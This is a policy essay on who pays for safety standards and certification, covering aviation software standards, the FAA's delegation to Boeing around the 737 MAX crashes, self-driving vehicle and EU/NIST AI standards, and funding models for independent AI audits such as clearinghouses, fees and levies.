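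An objective is something the maker has to achieve and document, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If software raises the spoilers only when the wheels are turning and the throttles are closed, one test must show that the spoilers stay down when the throttles are closed but the wheels aren't turning, and another that they stay down when the wheels are turning but the throttles are open. A decision with 10 conditions needs at least 11 such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

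The maker proposes DO-178C to the FAA as its means of compliance, and the agency, or company employees acting for it, reviews the work in stages. The standard isn't compulsory, but *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) describes DO-178C's predecessor as the primary means of getting approval for about two decades. An applicant can replace one of the objectives with a method that satisfies its intent. Rushby pointed out that the standard mostly doesn't state the intent, and that the Level A testing rule serves at least three purposes. A company with a new method therefore has to work out what other purposes the old one served.

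#### Cost and safety record

Manufacturers publish little about what compliance costs. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. A careful manufacturer would do much of that verification anyway, so the standard accounts for only part of the cost.

Aviation software has a very good safety record. Rushby found no crash in passenger service that investigators had blamed on a software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, likewise said that no aircraft loss in passenger service had been blamed on one, at a time when more than 22,000 certified jets were in use. In most incidents that did involve computers, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

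In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software pushed the nose down as designed, in response to a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of the software as less than catastrophic. A software standard offers little protection against that kind of mistake, because it takes the requirements and the severity rating from earlier safety work on the whole aircraft.

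It's hard to say how much of the good record is due to the standard, because aircraft makers also have long experience, a strong safety culture and thorough accident investigations to learn from. Graydon and Holloway conclude in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. One study that Daniels cites found no significant difference in anomalies between Level A and Level B software from a military transport aircraft. But a large difference would be surprising, because Level A adds only one objective to Level B and more checks by people outside the development team.

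Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, while a second team verified it to Level C and then did the extra work for Levels B and A. Counting the defects found and the hours spent would show what each level adds for the work it takes. Daniels warned that without such evidence, someone trying to cut costs could remove the part that matters. No single company has much reason to pay for this experiment, so it is a good candidate for public money.

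DO-178C came out about three years late, going by the planned 2008 finish date in Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012). Aviation could tolerate the delay because new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart.

### Self-driving vehicles

BSI, the UK's national standards body, runs a programme on automated vehicles with support from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV). The programme's outputs are free. Many are "publicly available specifications" (PAS), which sponsors pay BSI to write and which take less time to produce than formal standards. PAS 1881 covers the safety case for a trial on public roads. PAS 1883 defines terms for the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself, such as a dry motorway in daylight.

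A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, which UL published in 2020, applies the idea to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its main author was Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. The standard lists many hazards that a developer should consider, but it sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. A developer chooses its own methods and has to justify them to an independent assessor.

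Germany's economy ministry paid about €16 million towards PEGASUS, a project of roughly €35 million that ran from 2016 to 2019. Carmakers, suppliers and research institutes developed test methods for approving cars that drive themselves on motorways. They broke driving into scenarios, such as another car cutting in, and described each by a few numbers, such as the other car's speed and distance. A developer can then run thousands of variations in simulation, repeat some of them on a test track and check the results against real traffic. Two follow-on projects, VVM and SET Level, extended the work to city streets and to simulation tools.

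The carmakers in PEGASUS needed a way to test automated driving before they could sell it, so part of the grant probably paid for work they would have done anyway. They had less reason to develop a method that rivals could use.

#### What regulators adopted

The UN rules are the only ones of the four with direct legal force. Governments agreed UN Regulation 157 in 2020. It covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, at first at up to 60 kilometres per hour and later at up to 130. If one country that applies the regulation approves a car under it, the others accept the approval. Germany approved the first such system, from Mercedes-Benz, in 2021.

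British law adopted the safety case without making BSI's documents or UL 4600 compulsory. The Department for Transport (2022) published the recommendations of the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review British law. The Commissions wanted any company running vehicles with nobody in charge on board to submit a safety case and a documented safety management system. The safety case would cover remote oversight, maintenance, incidents and how the company learns from its mistakes. The person who signed it could face prosecution if the company misled the regulator.

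The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the licensing system and offences for giving false safety information, but it leaves most technical detail to regulations. It also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act names neither UL 4600 nor any BSI specification. BSI's documents have had more influence on trials, where the government's voluntary code of practice refers organisers to them.

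In the United States, federal regulators have discussed UL 4600 but haven't required it. PEGASUS's methods have spread less visibly, through international standards and approval rules that also use scenarios. On this evidence, public money for standards mostly bought ideas and vocabulary that regulators could use later. That may still be good value, since regulators would otherwise have had to develop them themselves.

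### NIST's voluntary AI standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress told it to write one. The framework sorts a company's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To "map" a hiring tool, for example, a company works out who uses it and whom it could harm. It then chooses ways to measure those harms and decides what to do about them. The framework doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

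NIST's framework is voluntary, but laws can give companies a reason to follow it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence in some cases if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI. This works much like the European presumption of conformity, except that NIST wrote the profile without knowing that Texas would use it that way.

In February 2026 NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, started work on standards for AI agents, which can send emails or buy goods on a user's behalf. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises support for industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme's page, describes the planned guidelines as voluntary. The National Science Foundation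 will invest in the open-source work.

Some of this is capability funding. A common protocol that lets an agent book a flight on any airline's website makes agents more useful and more widespread. Research on identity is closer to safety, because a bank needs to know whose agent is asking for a transfer. NIST lists wide adoption as a main aim and presents security partly as a way to earn the trust needed for adoption.

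The money for standards is also small compared with the money for testing. NIST requests 34 new AI posts in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and only one, the "AI Standards Architect", has "standards" in its title. That post would pay $143,913, about 3 percent of the new salaries. Other new staff might contribute to standards, but NIST describes their work as testing and research.

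### Europe's late AI standards

The EU relied on standards much more heavily, because the AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to JTC 21. The law requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be suitably accurate and robust, but engineers need a standard to know what that means in practice.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributed the delay to a large and diverse committee, limited resources and a tight timetable. He also noted that the Commission was asking for standards in areas where no state of the art existed. More staff could have eased the problems with the committee, resources and timetable, but not the lack of a state of the art.

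CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures the two organisations took in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a public enquiry went well, the standard would skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition.

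The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. One stated reason for the delay was that the standards were overdue.

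The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC published the first standard that month, on quality management systems, and were still developing the rest. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

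Because of the delay, people applying for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for the law's protections. Standards receive a tiny share of public AI spending, yet a shortage of them held up binding rules for a whole market. If another few million euros for editors and technical experts could have saved even a few months, it would probably have been among the EU's most useful safety spending. But the money wouldn't have helped much with subjects where experts had no good method to write down.

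### Do standards favour established firms?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. In reply, the Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and a headcount doesn't show who drafts the standards. Outsiders can't check, because the committee keeps its members' affiliations confidential.

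The Commission also argued that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a fair objection to banning company experts, but publishing their employers' names would exclude nobody. In a decision issued on 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and urged the Commission to press for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

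Compliance costs are a clearer disadvantage for small firms, because much of the work is the same however many units a company sells. Suppose a flight-software project costs £2 million to develop and, at the highest ratio, £14 million to verify. A supplier that sells 2,000 units pays £7,000 per unit for verification, while one that sells 100 pays £140,000. Rushby noted that relatively few companies develop aircraft systems and that most have long experience. Expensive standards may be part of the reason, although the aircraft business would be hard to enter even without them.

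The think tank CEPS and its partners estimated in 2021 that setting up a quality management system for AI from scratch would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. At the lower figure, setup alone would cost 19 percent of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €1 million, but 0.02 percent for one with sales of €1 billion. The AI Act lets some smaller firms use a simplified system, which should narrow the gap.

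#### When a standard helps small suppliers

A standard can also create a market for specialists. EEJournal (2007) described companies that sold operating systems for aircraft together with ready-made evidence of compliance with DO-178B. Buyers still had to prove that the software worked in their own systems, but they didn't have to produce all the evidence themselves. One supplier, LynuxWorks, was using a newer FAA procedure for reusable components. A small company can sell such a product to several aircraft makers because they all need the same kind of evidence.

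Missing standards can hurt small firms too. Smith gives the example of EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until standards were ready in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an outside assessment, because they couldn't rely on checking their own products. Large companies can absorb that cost more easily. The same is likely to happen with AI if the rules take effect before the standards are ready.

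A standard tends to help newcomers when they can prove something once and sell to many customers, and to hurt them when every product needs new evidence. Governments can influence this at low cost, for example by making the text free, as BSI does, or by paying for sample documents and free testing tools. A lack of basic information can also be a barrier. According to a post on the AI Standards Hub, a British website about AI standards, getting a clear picture of the AI Act standards had required insider access or piecing together fragments of minutes. The post's author built a free site to track them.

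#### Whether paying outsiders to attend made a difference

EU grants have helped organisations take an active part in writing standards. Small Business Standards, which receives about €1.65 million a year for all its work, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation ECOS seems mostly to monitor the AI work. Few of these bodies could have afforded this without public money, so the grants probably paid for much work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

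It is less clear whether they changed the standards. Small Business Standards leads the group that produced the first AI standard to appear, but that doesn't show that the standard is easier for small firms to follow. The emergency measures may also have reduced the influence of people outside the small drafting group. Committees normally record each comment on a draft and what they did about it. Researchers could use those records to compare how often JTC 21 accepted comments from large companies, small firms and consumer groups. CEN and CENELEC treat working documents as confidential, so the Commission could make access for researchers a condition of its funding.

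In Britain, a modest public programme helped an academic shape a standard that carmakers around the world can use. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was the technical author of BSI's PAS 1883 and then led work on ISO 34503, an international standard on the same subject. He might have had this influence without BSI, but the finished national specification gave the international committee a starting point.

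### Standards that come before tests

A performance standard sets a result that the product has to achieve, and a process standard sets out how the maker should work. UN Regulation 157 contains a good example of the first kind. In its original low-speed version, a car had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cut in ahead of it if the time to collision, in seconds, was greater than:

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

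Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is the braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds is the delay allowed before braking. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 11.8 metres. A tester can measure this on a track, and a start-up's car can pass as easily as a Mercedes. The rule was possible because the task was narrow and engineers already knew how to test braking.

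Without a test like that, a committee can usually agree only on good working practices, such as keeping records, reviewing designs and naming someone responsible. UL 4600 and NIST's framework consist mainly of such practices. In Europe, the first AI standard to appear covered quality management. But the Commission's checklist for standards favours reproducible tests and requirements on the product itself. When officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

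Process standards can be the best option when results can't be tested directly. Nobody can test whether software fails less than once in a billion hours, because 95 percent confidence would require a single computer to run for about 340,000 years without a failure. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, therefore concentrates on how people specify, write and check the software, and aviation's record suggests that this approach can work. But aviation had advantages that AI lacks, including similar products, slow change and decades of accident investigations.

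A process standard also favours firms that already have the process, and it can reward paperwork. Safety cases can reward paperwork too. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Many people believe that regulators need more skill to apply flexible standards than prescriptive ones, because they have to judge each argument on its merits. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, treated this as an open question and sketched experiments to test it. If the belief is right, a government that adopts a flexible standard to save money on writing detailed rules will need to spend more on examiners.

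Publishing process requirements early while paying for test development is better than waiting for perfect tests, which would leave products without any standard in the meantime. A later edition can then include measured limits. BSI's programme has taken a step towards this by proposing "digital commentary driving", in which an automated vehicle continuously records what it perceives and decides. Assessors might eventually turn those records into safety benchmarks. The text of a standard also has to be easy to update. DO-178C's committee handled this by putting new programming techniques into separate supplements and changing the core document as little as possible.

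## Who pays for independent certification

A safety standard achieves little unless someone checks that products meet it. In aviation, this checking takes years of work by engineers who could otherwise be designing aircraft. Governments can pay for it from taxes, charge the manufacturer a fee, or let the manufacturer's own employees do it. Governments face a similar choice over AI, where developers mostly test their own models or pick the outside evaluators.

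### How a new aircraft gets approved

Approval in the United States has seven phases, according to FAA's *How it Works* (2026):

1. The manufacturer describes the aircraft and applies for two certificates, one for the design and one for production. The FAA appoints a project manager and works out how many staff it needs.
2. The FAA decides which rules the design must meet. If an unusual feature falls outside the existing rules, it writes special conditions for that feature.
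3. The manufacturer proposes how to show that it meets each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA decides whether those methods are good enough.
4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality controls.
5. The manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments, and tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. The FAA checks the data, inspects the prototypes and oversees the official flight tests.
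6. The FAA confirms that the design meets every requirement and issues a type certificate.
7. The FAA checks that the factory can keep building the approved design and issues a production certificate.

Each new aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

Some of an examiner's work is fairly routine, such as comparing a prototype with its drawings. Choosing the rules and judging a safety assessment take more experience, because the examiner has to notice what the manufacturer left out. Changing the design is slow and expensive once the manufacturer has built an aircraft and is ready to fly it, so an examiner's time is usually worth more early on.

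Manufacturers can avoid part of the process by modifying an aircraft that already has a certificate, because parts that the changes don't affect can stay under older rules. Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and some of the rules it had to meet dated from that time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that this approach worked for individual changes but neglected how they affected one another.

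### Taxes, fees and company staff

The FAA doesn't charge American manufacturers for examining a design. Its money comes from general taxation and from taxes on tickets, fuel and cargo, so passengers pay for much of the work. The agency doesn't need to attract projects to pay its engineers, but its budget doesn't grow when more companies apply, and it can't hire without money from Congress.

EASA pays for much of its certification work with *user fees* charged to manufacturers. The fee for a new design depends mainly on the type and weight of the aircraft, and EASA charges by the hour for some other work. Its income therefore rises with its workload and falls when manufacturers postpone projects, although it still needs its experienced staff for later ones.

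Drug regulation in the United States provides some evidence on how fees affect examiners. Since 1992 drug companies have paid user fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to review deadlines in return. Reviews became much faster. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the FDA disputed their data. If they were right, the harm came from the deadlines, and a government could charge fees without agreeing to deadlines.

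The third arrangement is delegated certification, which uses the manufacturer's own staff. In testimony defending the practice, the Department of Transportation traced it to the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it can authorise a whole unit inside a company. By 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

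Delegation saves the government a lot of money. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that without it the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, as AIN (2019) reported. That is $180,000 per employee, and the total is about what the FAA's whole Aviation Safety office received in 2024. But Elwell was defending the system, and his figure assumes that the government would replace everyone who does delegated work. Taking back only the riskiest work would cost far less.

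The better argument for delegation is that the people building a new flight-control system usually understand it best. Most aviation authorities delegate some work for this reason, and European manufacturers have approved design organisations that check much of their own compliance. The regulator still has to decide which work is too important to delegate.

### What the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX

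The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff. The delegated work included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered the flight-control software MCAS (Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max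 certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). The FAA had originally kept the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers.

Meanwhile, Boeing was making MCAS more powerful. It had designed the software for sharp turns at high speed, but extended it to low speeds during flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and didn't think the assessment needed updating. It also assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft after each unwanted activation, so several activations would be no worse than one.

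The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings while playing down its importance. But according to an inspector general's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing didn't point it out to the FAA's certification engineers. The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals hadn't heard about the change either. Several certification engineers said they first got a full picture of the software in January 2019 (The Columbian).

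By then MCAS had already contributed to a crash. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered the system, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the previous day, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it.

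FAA managers were still going through their engineers' review of MCAS when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. As in the first crash, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

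### Why the examiners missed it

The international reviewers thought that a shortage of FAA staff may have contributed to the failure. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people. The office had about two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and they had to examine the work that the FAA had kept as well as supervise the work it had delegated.

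The FAA's shortage of engineers would have been cheap to fix without ending delegation. At Elwell's figure of $180,000 per employee, doubling the number of engineers from 24 to 48 would have cost about $4.3 million a year, less than 0.3 percent of his estimate for the 10,000 people needed to end delegation.

Expertise was a separate problem. Some of the 24 engineers had little experience, and the whole agency had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The shortage mattered particularly for the MAX because its safety depended on pilots recognising the fault quickly. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. A human factors specialist might have challenged the assumption even without seeing that result.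 But the FAA couldn't have hired enough experienced specialists quickly, because experience takes years to gain.

More staff wouldn't have solved the problem of pressure or stopped managers from ignoring their experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 percent of those who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". Employees who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to, so the true share is uncertain. The House committee's investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. One concerned the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and another the 787's lightning protection.

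The most damaging failure was probably the failure to disclose. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed not to present MCAS as a new function, because they feared that a new function would require more certification work and pilot training. One of those employees was supposed to be representing the FAA. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, so it didn't look closely at MCAS. The description of the software was also scattered across several documents. After the first crash, the agency concluded that even an independent reviewer couldn't have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment (Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

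Boeing's internal rules made it harder for examiners to learn about safety problems. The company expected employees acting for the FAA to resolve problems internally before involving the agency, and required them to report any technical conversation with it. In 2016 one such employee raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems behind the 737 MAX crashes, but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

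The investigators disagreed about delegation. The House committee's staff called it excessive and accused the FAA of serving the company it was supposed to regulate. The international team said that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That is also worrying, because it means a dangerous aircraft could be approved even when the process worked as intended.

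The international team's view that the MCAS design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been more involved seems best supported by the evidence. But EASA, which charges fees, also accepted the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work. EASA had recommended that Boeing submit a broader analysis of how failures combine, but Boeing kept it as an internal document. Paying examiners differently doesn't help much if they rely on the same incomplete information.

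### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt with disclosure and pressure more directly than with money:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilots. Knowingly withholding this information can lead to civil penalties.
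- Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who do certification work in a company's unit, and managers may not interfere with them.
- FAA staff can no longer earn bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules.

The Act also authorised more spending on engineers and human factors specialists, but as with the AI testing centre, authorising money doesn't provide it.

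The FAA had already changed its approach for the return of the MAX, which it approved in November 2020. According to HSToday, the agency kept the decisions on the design changes for its own staff. But the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Boeing also reorganised its certification unit. An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that the change had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's staff through pay and furlough decisions. Independence is hard to guarantee when the company pays the certifiers' salaries. The inspector general's website lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open. One is to update the rule for modified aircraft, which let parts of the MAX keep old requirements.

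Political pressure has also continued. The 2020 law set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing missed the deadline with the last two MAX versions, and in 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The exemption had a reasonable safety argument behind it, because pilots who switch between similar aircraft may make mistakes if the warnings differ. The FAA has since certified one of the two, the 737-10 (ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10*).

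#### Boeing gets some authority back

In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. This was a manufacturing failure, so it concerned the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories rather than its approval of designs. The FAA capped MAX production and put more inspectors in the factories, according to the Department of Transportation.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years and began to restore one part of it, the right to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

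Taking turns was a good idea because it let the FAA compare Boeing's work with its own. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, so the similar findings don't show how Boeing's staff would behave once the FAA stopped watching so closely. Occasional unannounced FAA weeks would be a cheap way to find out. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argued that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, which is a sensible use of scarce staff if they do it.

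Boeing's output has grown at the same time. The monthly limit on MAX production rose 24 percent, from 38 to 47, by the summer of 2026. In November Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new production line (Johnsson and Ostrower 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

It isn't clear whether the FAA's expertise has kept up. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 1,200 employees planned to leave under a federal resignation scheme. That figure covers the whole agency, so it doesn't show how many of them examined aircraft designs. In testimony to the House, Bedford said he was confident in the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Publishing the number of experienced engineers assigned to each project would let outsiders judge whether he was right to be confident.

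### Who gains from each arrangement

Suppose examining an aircraft design costs $20 million. Under delegation, the government spends $2 million on supervision, while the manufacturer spends $18 million on the examination and another $10 million on running an approved unit. These figures are invented, but they show how much the number of aircraft sold matters.

| Arrangement | Cost to government | Cost per aircraft if the maker sells 2,000 | Cost per aircraft if the maker sells 100 |
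|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | $20m | $0 | $0 |
| Full user fee | $0 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Delegation | $2m | $14,000 | $280,000 |

Taxpayer funding for aircraft certification helps both Boeing and a start-up. Boeing can't sell an airliner without a certificate, so it would pay for the examination if it had to, and public money almost entirely replaces what it would have spent anyway. A start-up might not be able to pay, so giving it the same money is more likely to lead to a new aircraft.

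Delegation costs large manufacturers more than free examination would, but it gives them control over timing. Boeing can assign another engineer immediately, while a competitor without a delegated unit may have to wait for the FAA. If the government lets its own staff shrink because the largest companies no longer need them, newcomers would face longer queues. The arrangement would then subsidize incumbents like Boeing without paying them directly.

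Fees save taxpayers money without giving the manufacturer control of the examination. They are hardest on small companies, but this is easy to correct. The FDA, for example, can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. A government could charge established aircraft makers the full cost of certification and use taxes to cover it for newcomers.

#### Electric aircraft as a test

New electric aircraft are a good test of these arrangements because many of the applicants are start-ups. Some of their designs, which take off vertically like helicopters and then fly on wings, didn't fit the FAA's existing categories. In 2022, after several companies had applied, the FAA changed which rules it would apply to them. The inspector general later found that gaps in the rules and disagreement within the agency had slowed progress. In late 2025, Joby Aviation, a Californian company that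 had applied in 2018, was still preparing for the FAA's official flight tests.

Examination was free, but delays still cost these companies money. If a start-up spends $30 million a month, a three-month delay costs it $90 million, several times the full fee in the example above. It might gladly pay the fee if that got it an answer sooner. Delegation offers newcomers less, because a company normally needs experience with FAA procedures before it can run its own unit. A newcomer can hire independent engineers whom the FAA has authorised, but they can't decide which rules apply to a new kind of aircraft.

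Europe's certification fees don't seem to have been a major obstacle. In 2020 EASA certified the first fully electric aeroplane, a two-seater from Pipistrel, a small Slovenian company. It was based on an aircraft EASA had already approved, which made certification easier. Two German companies developing electric air taxis, Lilium and Volocopter, became insolvent in 2024 before getting their aircraft certified. Lilium had raised more than $1 billion. Even a fee of $1 million a year for seven years would have been less than 1 percent of that.

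Well-funded start-ups can therefore probably afford fees, while a company building a light aircraft on a small budget may not be able to. Public money would help both most by paying for experts who can settle the rules for unusual designs early. That work also benefits later applicants, so it would be unfair to charge the first company for all of it.

### Paying for AI evaluation

AI developers generally decide who examines their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying on developers' own tests or on outside evaluators the developers select. This arrangement resembles delegated certification, except that the evaluators usually have no legal duty to a regulator.

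A developer that hires its own evaluators can give them access to an unreleased model within days, without waiting for a new law or a public budget, and can choose people who understand the particular risk. But an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to please the developer, and the developer controls what the evaluator sees. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has avoided the conflict over contracts by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It still depends on developers' permission to test their models.

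A government could also delegate formally by giving some of a developer's employees legal authority to block a release. They would know the model well and could examine it during training. The MAX case suggests that they would need a direct line to the regulator and protection from their managers. Even then, the government would need enough experts of its own to notice what those employees failed to report, so formal delegation would be a poor choice for a government that was only starting to build its expertise.

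#### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and decide which one examines each developer. Developers who chose to join would pay fees to support the auditors, but they couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

An experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013 is good evidence for assigning auditors this way. It covered 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

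The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI model's tendency to deceive its users. If two auditors reach different conclusions about a model, one may have been careless, or they may have used different tests. The clearinghouse would need to pay for some repeat evaluations and require auditors to keep detailed records.

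The biggest weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A developer with a dangerous model could stay out, just as robotaxi companies with poor records can keep their mileage secret. Membership might still spread if insurers or government buyers required it. Accreditation could also favour large auditing firms that can handle the paperwork, although the proposal is partly meant to give new firms steady funding. And the clearinghouse might not stay neutral. According to the Federation's own proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to political influence.

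#### Compulsory audits

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Compulsory audits reach developers who would never volunteer for one. They also give auditing firms steady demand, so the firms can hire and train people before the work begins. Because the law covers only large developers, smaller ones avoid the cost.

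But a developer may release several models between annual audits. And if an auditor confirms only that a company followed its own safety plan, the company's models may still be unsafe, as the MAX was even though everyone followed the process. If developers choose their auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, the audits will also have the weakness that the Gujarat experiment corrected. Illinois could combine its requirement with a clearinghouse's method of assigning auditors.

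#### Fees and levies

A government testing body could charge a fee for each model it examines. The fees would match its income to its workload, as EASA's do, and the companies creating the risk would pay them. But a flat fee would favour the largest developers, as fixed compliance costs do. A developer might also delay submitting a model, or present a new one as a minor update, to avoid another fee.

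A levy is a regular charge that a company owes whether or not anyone examines its products that year. If large developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise $50 million, more than three times what the American testing centre received in fiscal 2026. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay $25 million, while one with revenue of $10 million would pay $5,000. The government could exempt the smaller developer because $5,000 is hardly worth collecting.

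A levy would be more likely than general taxation to fund tests that wouldn't otherwise happen, as long as lawmakers didn't cut the testing body's existing budget by the same amount. It would also let the body test models that no developer had asked it to examine. The main danger is dependence on a few companies. If one of them paid half the levy, the people examining its models might worry when it threatened to move abroad or lobbied for a lower rate. Setting the rate in law for several years would reduce that pressure. Basing the levy on sales within the country would also help, because a company would then save nothing on the levy by moving abroad.

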